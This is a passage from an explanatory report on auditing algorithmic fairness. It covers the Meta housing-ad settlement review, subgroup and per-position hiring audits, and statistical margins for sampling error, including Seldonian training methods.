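For each housing ad, Meta gave Guidehouse totals for potential and actual impressions by group, along with the variance it had calculated. Guidehouse recalculated the coverage and matched Meta's figures on all eight targets. This confirms that Meta's arithmetic was correct, but not that the counts it used were accurate.

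To check how Meta produces the counts, Guidehouse created artificial data on 10 million users and 10,000 ads, which Meta ran through its own software. Meta's samples of users were consistent with random sampling, and its race estimates almost matched Guidehouse's. The privacy noise could change the verdict on a single ad. In 30 runs on identical data, one ad's variance ranged from 3.12% to 14.07%. Across all ads, the noise raised coverage by only 0.2 to 0.6 points. Guidehouse also tried a stricter rule for assigning race, which required a probability of 60% instead of Meta's 50%. Coverage under the stricter rule differed by up to 2.3 points, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. Meta's smallest margin on race was 3.7 points, so neither effect looks large enough to have turned a fail into a pass.

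Guidehouse then counted every ad in the real data with an undersized sample or inconsistent totals as a failure. Meta still met every target. Its narrowest margin was on ads with at least 300 impressions, where 83.0% had a race variance within 10% and the target was 80.1%. More ads had a race variance just below each threshold than just above it, but Guidehouse considered this only in relation to the noise. The same pattern would appear without tuning if the number of ads fell as variance rose.

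As Imana and colleagues point out, the reviewer ran no test ads and saw no individual records, so it had little way to confirm who had seen an ad. It also received no information on costs. The settlement required it to verify the coverage figures, which it could do without learning whether more people were seeing housing ads.

### What the terms permit

Imana and colleagues identify three ways to satisfy the settlement without improving people's access to housing. They derive these from the wording of the terms, not from how Meta behaved.

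The settlement terms count impressions rather than people. An ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has a delivery ratio of 0.5 for each sex. If the eligible ratios are also 0.5, the variance is zero, even though 100 men and only one woman saw the ad. Imana and colleagues would instead measure reach, the number of different people who see the ad. The baseline would also need to change, because the eligible ratio gives a person who saw 300 ads last month ten times the weight of one who saw 30.

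Coverage also gives every ad the same weight, whether it had a thousand impressions or a million. A platform could therefore correct the small ads and leave the largest ones in the share that is allowed to exceed the threshold. To estimate how much this could matter, Imana and colleagues used about 33,000 US political ads from 2024, which had 1.3 billion impressions in total. They assumed that housing ads vary similarly in size.

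| Coverage target for race | Ads a platform may leave out | Impressions left out if it picks ads at random | Impressions left out if it picks the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% within a variance of 10% | 19% | 19% | 78.9% |
| 61% within a variance of 5% | 39% | 39% | 90.3% |

This calculation is hypothetical, and they offer no evidence that Meta favoured small ads. They recommend separate coverage targets for different audience and budget sizes, and they want the reviewer to compare the ads that meet the thresholds with those that don't. Guidehouse already received the number of impressions for each ad, so it could have done part of this by reporting what share of all impressions came from ads within the thresholds.

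Finally, the terms allow levelling down, which means reducing one group's impressions without increasing the other's. Variance depends only on each group's share of impressions, not on the total. Suppose an ad gets 600 impressions among women and 400 among men, and the eligible ratios are equal. Withholding 200 impressions from women reduces the variance from 10% to zero, but men get no more impressions than before. With a fixed budget, the over-served group will usually have to lose some impressions, but the other group should then gain them.

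Imana and colleagues suggest requiring that the system not reduce an ad's total impressions. To enforce this, a regulator would need to know how many impressions the ad would have had without the system. Meta would probably have to run some ads without correction for comparison, which would leave those ads' audiences skewed.

### The paired-ad experiments

Imana and colleagues tested the system by running the same ad with and without it. Advertisers must declare housing ads, so the researchers could not run a real housing ad with the system off. Instead, they used ads for other things and declared one copy of each as housing. They inferred from public statements that this would switch the system on. The six ads promoted a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product.

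Each audience came from a list of 30,000 North Carolina voters with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Meta does not report viewers' race, so the researchers arranged the lists to let them infer it from viewers' locations. They ran each ad on three audiences to measure sex and three to measure race, giving 36 pairs. Each copy ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget, and the copies averaged about 1,500 impressions.

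The variance for race was above 10% in all 18 pairs without the system. With it, the variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The variance for sex needed less correction because it was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs without the system.

The race result is partly circular. Outsiders cannot see Meta's eligible ratios, so Imana and colleagues estimated them by averaging the delivery ratios of the ads that ran with the system on. Those ads were bound to lie fairly close to their own average. If the system had pushed all of them too far in one direction, this test would not have detected it. But the experiments show that six very different ads reached audiences of similar racial make-up with the system on, as they should when the eligible audiences are alike.

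But with the system on, the ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02%. These figures largely reflect the same effect, because if both copies spend their $20, a 9.82% fall in reach raises the cost per person by about 11%. Meta normally bids on the advertiser's behalf and does not disclose the system's adjustments, so an advertiser could not tell why the ad had become more expensive.

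In four of the six pairs for the hair product, both groups lost reach, which is levelling down. In a fifth, one group lost a substantial number of viewers without a corresponding gain in the other. These results are evidence of what Meta's system did, not only of what the terms allowed, but they come from one product and small campaigns. The two copies of each ad also ran on different audiences, to avoid bidding against each other, and may have faced different competition from other advertisers. Any other effect of declaring an ad as housing would also count as an effect of the system.

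Meta later voluntarily extended the system to employment and credit ads, for which the settlement set no targets. Imana and colleagues also ran the hair-product ad under those labels. Black users received 60–65% of impressions without the system, 55–60% when the ad ran as employment or credit, and 43–44% when it ran as housing. The variance stayed above 10% under both the employment and credit labels. This suggests that the voluntary version is weaker, although the comparison used only one ad on three audiences.

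### Splitting the budget

The higher cost may come from Meta's method more than from the goal of a balanced audience. Imana and colleagues tested a simpler approach, in which the advertiser divides the budget equally among the groups and runs a separate campaign for each. They spent $5 each on campaigns for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and compared the combined result with a single $20 campaign under Meta's system. They ran this comparison 36 times, with the same six ads.

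In the vast majority of comparisons, splitting the budget reached more Black users, more white users, more men and more women, at a lower cost per person. The researchers plot these results but give no average, so the size of the gain is unclear. They caution that equal budgets do not guarantee equal impressions, because some groups cost more to reach. Splitting the budget might therefore miss a variance target, and if the groups in the eligible audience differ in size, the budgets would have to match each group's share.

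Housing advertisers could not easily do this themselves. They often don't know the sex or race of the people they target, and the settlement barred Meta from offering them targeting options based on either. Imana and colleagues propose that Meta split the budget for them, using its existing race estimates. Meta would then have to assign each user to a racial group to decide which campaign they see, whereas it had proposed using the estimates only for aggregate measurements. A regulator would have to weigh the wider reach against this more direct use of race.

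### After June 2026

The settlement's term was to end on 27 June 2026. No extension or replacement appears to be public. Unless the parties agreed to one, the settlement no longer requires Meta to meet the targets or report its coverage. The government's promise not to sue Meta over the same allegations also lasted only for the term, but the government permanently gave up its claims from before the settlement. The most recent reviewer's report listed on the U.S. Department of Justice's case page is the fifth, which Guidehouse updated in December 2024. The department last updated the page in January 2025, about 17 months before the term was to end.

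## Deciding which groups and decisions are measured separately

The Meta settlement had one set of coverage targets for sex and another for estimated race, but none for combinations of the two. An ad that went mainly to Black men and white women could have met both sets. A model can also satisfy a tolerance limit for every group an auditor measures while the harm falls on a smaller group, or occurs in particular decisions, whose results the auditor averaged with others.

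### A four-cell example

Suppose a model screens 400 applicants, 100 from each combination of sex and group.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 60% selected | 40% selected | 50% |
| Women | 40% selected | 60% selected | 50% |
| Both sexes | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who compares men with women finds an impact ratio of 1 and a parity gap of 0, and gets the same result when comparing group A with group B. But women in group A and men in group B have a selection rate of 40%, compared with 60% for everyone else. Their impact ratio is 0.67, which is below four-fifths.

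*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. In the paper's example, a model selects only Black men and white women, and it selects all of them. Measured separately, men, women, Black people and white people are each selected half the time, but no Black women or white men are selected.

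A developer can produce such a pattern without intending to. The four selection rates can differ between the sexes, between the groups, or between the two diagonals of the table, and the limits do not cover the diagonals. Five yes-or-no attributes produce 32 cells, whose rates can differ in 31 independent ways. Limits on the single attributes cover only five of these. If any of the other 26 differences makes the model more accurate, optimising the model will produce it.

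In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018), Kearns, Neel and colleagues checked whether this happens on real data. They trained models to predict violent crime, bar exam results, student performance and income, and equalised false positive rates on each protected attribute separately. They then searched for badly treated subgroups and often found substantial disparities. The data sets were small (396 to 2,053 records), and the researchers measured the disparities on the training data. The results show that ordinary training can produce the problem, but not how common it is in deployed systems.

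### Searching for the worst-treated subgroup

Checking one group is easy, because the auditor only has to compare its selection rate with the overall rate. But 20 yes-or-no attributes produce more than a million cells. Kearns and colleagues therefore define a large family of groups by rule, such as all combinations of protected attributes, and require for every group *g* in it that

$$\text{share of population}(g)\times\left|\,\text{selection rate}(g)-\text{overall rate}\,\right|\le\gamma$$

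For the men of group A in the example, the left side is 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025, so the model would fail if *γ* were 0.02.

The family of groups needs some restriction, because otherwise a critic could define a group as the people an imperfect model gets wrong and accuse the model of unfairness to them. Kearns and colleagues weight each gap by the group's size because nobody can reliably estimate the rate of a tiny group. The weighting has a serious drawback, however, because it can make a large gap look small. If a group makes up 1% of applicants and the model rejects all of them, the left side is only 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.005, a fifth of the figure for the men of group A. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) repeats an earlier criticism that the weighting may leave small groups without adequate protection.

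To find the worst group without listing them all, the auditor trains a second program to predict the model's decisions from the protected attributes alone. In the four-cell example, a program given only an applicant's sex, or only their membership in A or B, is correct 50% of the time. A program given both can reach 60% by predicting "selected" for men of A and women of B. Kearns and colleagues prove that any such improvement over the overall rate points to a group that the model treats differently.

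Kearns and colleagues also prove that this search is as hard as finding the best rule of a given form when no rule fits the data perfectly. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm can guarantee an answer to that problem in a reasonable time for every data set. Ordinary learning methods often work in practice, so an auditor can use them to find violations, but failing to find any doesn't prove there are none. They used linear regression as a shortcut, but a linear regression on sex and group alone would find nothing in the four-cell example, because neither attribute has any effect by itself. The auditor would have to add the combination of the two as an input.

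A developer can use the same search during training. One program looks for the worst-treated group, another adjusts the model to reduce the disparity for that group, and they repeat this many times. On data about 1,994 US communities with 18 protected attributes, the resulting crime-prediction models ranged from a 12% error rate with a *γ* of 0.025 to a 21% error rate with no measured unfairness. Always predicting low crime gave a 30% error rate, so removing the measured disparities lost about half of the most accurate model's improvement over that baseline.

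Later researchers have mainly studied how much data these audits need. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026), for instance, notes that several measures of disparity across combined groups require samples that grow exponentially, and describes a newer measure designed to need fewer cases.

### Hiring decisions, position by position

Averaging can also hide harm when an auditor combines decisions about different jobs. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. One vendor, pymetrics, screened all of them and supplied the data without a right to veto the research. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model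 to distinguish how at least 50 current employees in the role played from how random people in its database did. The models recommended 58% of applicants on average. The researchers treated the rest as rejected, because a typical position drew more applications than people could read.

Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is 0.90, so the vendor passes the four-fifths rule. The vendor's researchers had reported similar pooled results. But US guidelines apply the rule to each job, so Bommasani and colleagues repeated the analysis for each position.

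They included a position only if at least 30 of its applicants had reported their race. They counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was also statistically significant, with *z* of at least 1.96 in

$$z=\frac{s_1-s_2}{\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

Here *s*₁ is the selection rate of the most selected group, *s*₂ is that of the group in question, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants in each, and *p̂* is the selection rate of the two groups combined. If a model selects 60 of 100 people from one group and 45 of 100 from another, the ratio is 0.75 and *z* is 2.12, so the position counts. With the same rates but only 40 people in each group, *z* falls to 1.34 and the position does not count.

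Testing 772 positions would produce about 19 false alarms, because chance alone gives a *z* of 1.96 or more in a given direction about 2.5% of the time. The 0.8 requirement would remove some of these. The researchers therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which ranks the tests by p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large if the model treated the groups alike. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/772, the next with 2 × 0.05/772 and so on, and accepts every result up to the last one that falls below its threshold. On average, no more than about 5% of the accepted results should be false alarms.

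| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact, before correction | 136 | 75 |
| Positions with adverse impact, after correction | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Applications to those positions | 39,986 (25.9%) | 115,317 (14.7%) |
| People who applied to at least one of them | 36,921 (30.7%) | 105,118 (18.5%) |
| Extra recommendations needed to match the most selected group | 11,513 | 29,320 |

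Of the Black applicants, 31% applied to positions with adverse impact against their group, as did 19% of the Asian applicants. The shares of applications are lower, at 26% and 15%. *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary for Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), reports these lower figures as shares of applicants, and Dunham's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (2026) repeats the error.

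Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, explained the pattern to Dunham with the example of a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs, so that the average looks balanced. The results suggest that the average hid the 82 positions with large gaps more because many other positions had small gaps than because of such reversals. White applicants faced adverse impact in only four positions, and the pooled ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants is not balanced either. Even grouping positions by occupation hid nearly all of the adverse impact, except in architecture and engineering. Bommasani and colleagues point out that official guidance for New York City's law on hiring software appears to let an auditor merge data from several employers in this way.

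Dividing applicants by both race and sex raises the figures. About 44% of applications from Black women went to positions with adverse impact against Black women. Part of this increase may come from the method. Dividing applicants this way creates more and smaller groups, and each group's rate is compared with the highest group's rate. The highest of many noisy rates tends to be an overestimate.

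The study does not show that pymetrics or any employer meant to discriminate, or that anyone pooled the data to hide a disparity. The games included no questions about race, and pymetrics says it tries to remove adverse impact from every model before use. Outside researchers it funded found that the seven models they inspected were trained with a constraint meant to remove it. Real applicants may have differed from the people pymetrics tested its models on, but Bommasani and colleagues could not see how it developed the models. They also lacked data on how well applicants would have done the job, so they could not judge whether the models were valid or the disparities illegal. Their results come from one vendor with an unusual, game-based method.

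About 62% of applicants did not report belonging to any of the four racial groups. The researchers expect they undercounted adverse impact as a result, because they missed affected applicants and had to leave out many positions. The measured ratios could also be too high or too low if people who report their race differ from those who don't.

Analysing each position separately can miss people who are rejected for every position they apply to. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation for any of them, more than if the decisions had been independent. An auditor can detect this only by linking each person's results across employers. When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models, every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52. But people would have to apply to about 25 related positions to bring the risk of rejection from all of them below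 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

### The Barcelona employment agency

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports a similar contrast at Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency. Its analysts search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial platform, review the profiles it returns and send a shortlist to the employer. The audit covered about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings from 2017 to 2022. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, which implies a hiring rate about 0.93 times that of men. This difference was not statistically significant, but shortlisting rates for particular kinds of job showed a different pattern.

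| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

The ratio was also low, at 0.77, for women aged 46 to 55 compared with men of the same age. Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit of the overall hiring figures would have missed these gaps. She is right, but the figures she compares differ in the stage of the process they cover as well as in their level of detail. Even an audit of overall figures might have found a gap if it had measured shortlisting, where men were ahead by about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 and 1.3 points in 2022. The hiring figures are less certain than the shortlisting figures because the agency does not systematically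 collect employers' final decisions.

She describes no correction for multiple comparisons. The mid-salary and full-time gaps have p-values below 0.001, so they would still be significant after a Bonferroni correction for 50 tests. But the tests assume that the pairings are independent, and the same candidate can appear in many of them, so the evidence is probably somewhat weaker than the p-values indicate.

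The data do not include candidates' qualifications or work experience, and TalentClue did not disclose how it ranks candidates. Galdón-Clavell therefore could not separate the effects of the candidate pool, the platform and the analysts, and she does not attribute the gaps to any of them.

Ratios are of limited use for two other groups. Non-binary candidates had an impact ratio of 0.295, but this is based on 285 records, of which about 10 led to a shortlisting. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of the city's workforce but were absent from the data. An auditor cannot calculate a selection rate for a group with no applicants, and would notice the absence only by comparing the data with the local workforce.

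### What finer measurement costs

Dividing people into more groups leaves fewer people in each one. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) gives the example of a survey with 6 options for religion, 7 for race, 20 for country of origin and 3 for sexual orientation. That makes 2,520 combinations, and there is no obvious point at which to stop dividing.

Ferrara and colleagues calculate when a group is too small for any disparity to be statistically significant. If a model rejects half of all applicants, a disparity in a group of 10 is significant only if at least 9 are rejected. If the model rejects 90%, a group needs at least 35 members, even if all of them are rejected. Disparities affecting small groups are therefore especially hard to detect at highly selective employers. Detecting moderate disparities takes far more data. *KAISEN* (2026), a benchmark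 for models that predict patients' risks, estimates that an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap requires roughly 8,000 patients per group. None of its 78 subgroups is that large. The median subgroup has 308 patients, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, has 30.

Testing more groups also produces more false alarms. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction lets the auditor cap the average share of flags that are false. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) sets this cap at 10% in an audit of COMPAS, on the grounds that a mistaken flag does less damage than a mistaken certificate of fairness. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) proves a similar guarantee for tests against a tolerance limit, but only for groups that do not overlap. An auditor who tests both women and Black women cannot rely on that proof, because the second group is part of the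 first.

Requiring strong evidence gives a developer an incentive to leave harm in small groups. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a score that counts only the part of a gap that chance cannot explain. If the gap is 12 points and its confidence interval runs from 3 to 21, the score is 3. If the group is smaller and the interval runs from −5 to 29, the score is 0. This stops a developer from sacrificing accuracy to correct random noise, but an auditor who reads the 0 as a pass has exempted the group from the limit. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) warns against lowering the standard of fairness to make estimation possible. (New York's rules go further and let auditors leave very small categories out.)

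Missing demographic data shrink subgroups that are already small. In Barcelona, 24% of records lacked gender and 14.5% lacked country of origin, and a record missing either can't be used to study the two together. An auditor can ask more people for the information or estimate it, as Meta does with race. Asking raises privacy concerns, and many people decline. Estimates put some people in the wrong group, which can hide a disparity.

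### A rule for choosing groups

A rule-maker can limit these costs by publishing a short list of groups and searching for others without announcing them.

1. Measure each decision at the level where someone makes it. In hiring, this means each position and each stage. An auditor may combine positions that are too small to test alone if they share a model and a cutoff, but should publish which ones.
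2. Announce a core list containing each protected attribute, the pairs of attributes that the data can support, and any group with a history of complaints. If a group with such a history is too small to test, collect more data on it instead of dropping it.
3. Tell the developer that the limit also applies to other combinations of the named attributes above a stated size, but not which ones the auditor will test. The developer then knows the rule but cannot tune the model to a few chosen cells.
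4. Find the unannounced groups by searching, not only by drawing lots. If one of 40 possible cells is badly treated and the auditor draws five at random, the chance of picking it is only 12.5%. A better method is to split the data at random, search one half for the three worst-treated groups and test only those three on the other half. A Bonferroni correction then divides the 5% level by 3 instead of 40. The price is that each half contains half as many people, which makes confidence intervals about 1.4 times as wide.
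5. Give every group one of three results: within the limit, over the limit, or unresolved. Publish the number of people behind each result, and do not count an unresolved group as a pass. Tang and colleagues distinguish certifying a violation, which needs strong evidence, from screening for early warnings, which can tolerate more false alarms. An unresolved group with a large measured gap is a good reason to collect more data.
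6. Report how many records lack each attribute, and compare the people in the data with the population that the system is meant to serve. In Barcelona, this comparison revealed the missing candidates over 55.

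## Setting a margin for sampling error

An auditor can only estimate a model's true gap from the gap in an audit set, the cases on which the auditor measures the model. In the 800-place example, 50 swaps bring the selection rates to 45% and 35%, so a developer facing a limit of 0.10 (10 percentage points) would stop there. Suppose these rates hold for all future applicants, and the auditor draws 1,000 people at random from each group. The measured gap might be 0.08 in one audit set and 0.12 in another. It is below the true gap about as often as above it, so if the auditor just compares it with 0.10, the model passes about half the time.

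Without tuning, sampling error would seldom change an audit's verdict, because few models would have a gap close to the limit. A model whose true gap is far from the limit, such as 0.02 or 0.25, gets the same verdict almost every time. But when the limit is binding, the best permitted model has a gap right at the limit, so tuning puts many models where an audit is least reliable. Ferrara and colleagues object to comparing a single estimate with a threshold because the comparison treats a group of 10 people like a group of 10,000.

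In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) measured how much harder an audit becomes near the limit. They audited models that use census records to predict who earns more than $50,000, with a tolerance of 0.05 on the gap between men and women. The auditor queried one record at a time and stopped when the evidence clearly favoured either verdict, or when the budget or the records ran out. They repeated each audit 20 times.

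| Measure | True gap | Average number of queries | Audits with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 0.17 | 191–215 | 0% |
| Selection rate | 0.09 | 2,349–2,412 | 25–30% |
| Share of true positives found | 0.075–0.082 | 2,492–2,751 | 70–80% |

The results in the last row depend on more than distance from the limit, because that measure uses only people who really earn more than $50,000, and there were just 3,362 of them. An audit of all 3,362 always gave the right verdict only because the researchers had calculated the "true" gap from the same records.

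### Calculating the margin

The margin is the distance by which a measured result must beat the limit to allow for error. To set it, the auditor needs the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. For a parity gap between groups with selection rates *p* and sizes *n*, it is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n_A}+\frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n_B}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.45\times0.55}{1000}+\frac{0.35\times0.65}{1000}}\approx 0.022$$

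In large samples, the measured gaps follow a bell curve around the true gap, and only 5% of them fall more than 1.645 standard errors below it. The margin is therefore 1.645 × 0.0218 = 0.036, and a model passes only if its measured gap is 0.064 or less. A model with a true gap of exactly 0.10 has a 5% chance of passing, and a model with a larger true gap has a smaller chance. This is a one-sided 95% margin because it guards only against passing a model whose true gap is over the limit.

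The smaller group largely determines the margin. With 1,000 people from group A but only 100 from group B, the standard error is 0.050 and the margin is 0.083, so the measured gap can be at most about 0.017. Increasing group A to a million people would raise that maximum only to 0.022.

A developer who wants the true gap to equal the required figure would make 68 swaps instead of 50 in the first case, and lose 2,346 points of predicted value instead of 1,275. With the smaller audit set, it would make 92 swaps and lose 4,278 points, so the margin gives the developer a reason to pay for more data.

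The developer also needs some room of its own, since a model with a true gap of 0.064 would still fail half the time. For an 80% chance of passing, the true gap has to be about 0.046. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, give a formula for the sample size that a given chance of passing requires. Applied to this example, with limit *L* and true gap *g*, it becomes

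$$n\ge\frac{0.475\,(1.645+0.842)^2}{(L-g)^2}$$

where 0.475 is the sum of the two *p*(1 − *p*) terms. A model with a true gap of 0.05 needs about 1,200 people per group. At 0.08 it needs about 7,300, and at 0.09 about 29,000, because halving the distance to the limit quadruples the sample.

The four-fifths rule also needs a margin. With 1,000 people per group, the usual method, which uses the logarithm of the impact ratio, would require a measured ratio of about 0.88 to establish that the true ratio is at least 0.80. The model that stopped after 56 swaps, at 0.802, would fall well short.

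The standard error formula assumes that the auditor drew people independently and at random, which isn't true of the Barcelona data because it includes repeated candidates. The bell curve also requires enough people, so Ferrara and colleagues use it only when at least 30 people in the group and at least 30 outside it got each outcome. For smaller numbers, they use a simulation based on Bayesian statistics.

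Standard errors can also be wrong when auditors use regression to adjust a gap for legitimate factors. Regression software normally calculates them on the assumption that the outcome contains random noise, but a pricing algorithm always quotes the same price for the same profile. Huang and Hooker derive a correction and apply it to quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois. The usual standard errors were sometimes too large and sometimes too small, differing from the corrected ones by a factor of up to 2.6.

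### A margin with fewer assumptions

Some auditors may prefer a margin that doesn't depend on the bell curve. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, use

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{n}}$$

where *n* is the size of the smaller group and *δ* is the accepted chance of error. They state it from the developer's side, as the distance below the limit at which a model passes with probability of at least 1 − *δ*. An auditor can use the same formula in reverse, as a margin on the measured gap. With *n* = 1,000 and *δ* = 0.05 it gives 0.094, nearly the whole tolerance, and the model would have to show a gap of 0.006.

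This is 2.6 times the first margin, even though the data and the nominal 5% are the same. Changing one assumption at a time shows where the difference comes from.

| Change | Margin |
|---|---|
| Bell curve with the measured selection rates | 0.036 |
| Use the selection rates that give the largest error (50%) | 0.037 |
| Allow for errors in both directions in each group, and add the two groups' largest errors | 0.071 |
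| Replace the bell curve with Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any sample size | 0.094 |

The third row accounts for more than half of the increase. An auditor can avoid much of it because large errors in both groups seldom occur together, and an auditor worried about passing a bad model has to guard against errors in only one direction. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the difference between the groups, in one direction, gives a margin of 0.055 and still assumes nothing about the selection rates. With 1,000 people per group and rates near 40%, the bell curve is accurate enough, so 0.036 is the sensible choice. The more cautious formulas make more sense for small groups or very rare outcomes.

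### Limits that no model can meet

If the margin is larger than the tolerance, a model fails even with a measured gap of zero. With 100 people in each group, the bell-curve margin is 0.113, so no model could pass at a tolerance of 0.10. With Godinot and colleagues' margin, no model could pass at that tolerance if the smaller group has fewer than 877 people. The audit set they drew from the COMPAS data has 264 people in the smaller group by sex. Their formula gives a margin of 0.18 there, while the bell curve gives at most 0.056.

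Limits on harm have the same problem. Suppose a chatbot's true rate of dangerous answers is exactly 1%, the limit. It has a 37% chance of giving no dangerous answers to 100 randomly drawn questions, so a perfect score on 100 questions proves little. To keep the chance of such a chatbot passing below 5%, an auditor needs to require no dangerous answers to 299 questions, or at most 4 to 1,000 questions.

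A rule-maker can calculate all this before publishing a limit. If the smallest group is too small, the best remedy is to collect more data, and another is to accept a lower confidence level. At 80% confidence with 100 people per group, the margin is 0.058, so a model could pass with a result of 0.042. However, a model exactly on the limit would then pass one audit in five instead of one in twenty.

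### Training methods that include the margin

A developer can build the margin into training instead of discovering at the audit that the model falls short. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) proposed a family of methods for this, called Seldonian algorithms. The user specifies a measure of undesirable behaviour, a limit on it, and the largest acceptable chance of exceeding the limit. The algorithm then takes three steps.

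1. It divides the data into two parts.
2. It uses the first part to choose a candidate, looking for a model that performs well and is likely to pass the test in the next step.
3. It tests the candidate on the second part. If the measured gap plus the margin is within the limit, it releases the model. Otherwise it reports "No Solution Found".

An earlier version of the work, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), explains that the two parts must be separate because a search with access to the test data could bias the result. Separating them leaves less data for the test. If the developer has 1,000 people per group and holds out half of them, the margin rises from 0.036 to 0.051, and the candidate must show 0.049.

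The search in the second step compares many candidates on the same data, so the winner tends to look fairer than it is. The guarantee still holds, because it depends only on the third step, but more candidates fail that step. To reduce these failures, *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (2023) doubles the width of the confidence interval during the search. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) also widens it. Both papers apply the method to representations, which are processed versions of the data that other developers can use to build their own models.

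Thomas and colleagues tested their method on 43,303 Brazilian students, predicting university grades from nine entrance exams. Three standard algorithms overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's, with a difference of about 0.3 points on a 4-point scale. The Seldonian versions had to keep this difference within 0.05 points with 95% confidence. They met this limit and never returned "No Solution Found", according to UMass' *AI Safety*, a website by the same researchers.

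In a second experiment, the algorithms predicted which students would have a grade average above 3.0, under each of five definitions of fairness. Given a reasonable amount of data, the Seldonian algorithms found solutions without losing much accuracy, and only they reliably met all five limits. Two established fairness tools, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, each violated at least one. This comparison probably exaggerates the value of the margin, because according to the researchers' website, the two tools failed partly because they have no general way for users to enter their own definition of fairness.

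The method can also limit physical harm. In simulations of a person with type 1 diabetes, an algorithm learned how much insulin to inject before meals. Even though a standard version was penalised for low blood sugar, it often proposed doses that made it more common. The Seldonian version never did so in 200 trials, and it found a safe improvement with one to five months of data.

Later versions handle harms that appear after a decision. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) describes one that releases a model only if it passes a separate high-confidence test for every limit. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify only the solution it produces and cannot regulate a model that someone else has already trained. An auditor can still use the third step, testing a finished model on new data with a margin.

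### Who bears the error

So far the developer has had to prove that its model is within the limit. A rule could instead require the auditor to prove that the model is over it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares this choice to a legal presumption. A statistical test starts from a default claim, the null hypothesis, and rejects it only on strong evidence. If the default is that the model complies, the burden of proof falls on the auditor.

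Tang and colleagues' test for certifying a violation works on this basis. It flags a model exactly on the limit in only 5% of audits. In the running example, the auditor would have to find a gap above 0.136 to flag a model. Huang and Hooker use a method called equivalence testing, which puts the burden of proof on the firm. Drug regulators use it to decide whether two medicines have the same effect, since failing to detect a difference doesn't show that there isn't one. The table gives the chance that a model passes under each rule, with 1,000 people per group.

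| True gap | Developer must prove compliance (0.064 or less) | No margin (0.10 or less) | Auditor must prove breach (0.136 or less) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 74% | 99% | over 99% |
| 0.08 | 23% | 82% | 99% |
| 0.10 | 5% | 50% | 95% |
| 0.12 | under 1% | 18% | 77% |
| 0.15 | under 1% | 1% | 26% |

If the auditor bears the burden of proof, a developer gains from having little data. With 100 people per group, the auditor would need to find a gap above 0.213, so even the untuned model, with its true gap of 0.20, would pass more often than not. New York City's rules may shrink samples further, because they bar auditors from using inferred race or sex, which excludes people who don't report these.

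US discrimination law also puts the first burden of proof on the challenger. Raghavan and Kim compare two firms that each hire 30% of men and 20% of women. One has 100 applicants of each sex and the other has 10. The disparity is stronger evidence at the firm with more applicants, but it isn't statistically significant at the conventional 5% level for either firm. Nor could either firm prove that its true gap is within 10 percentage points.

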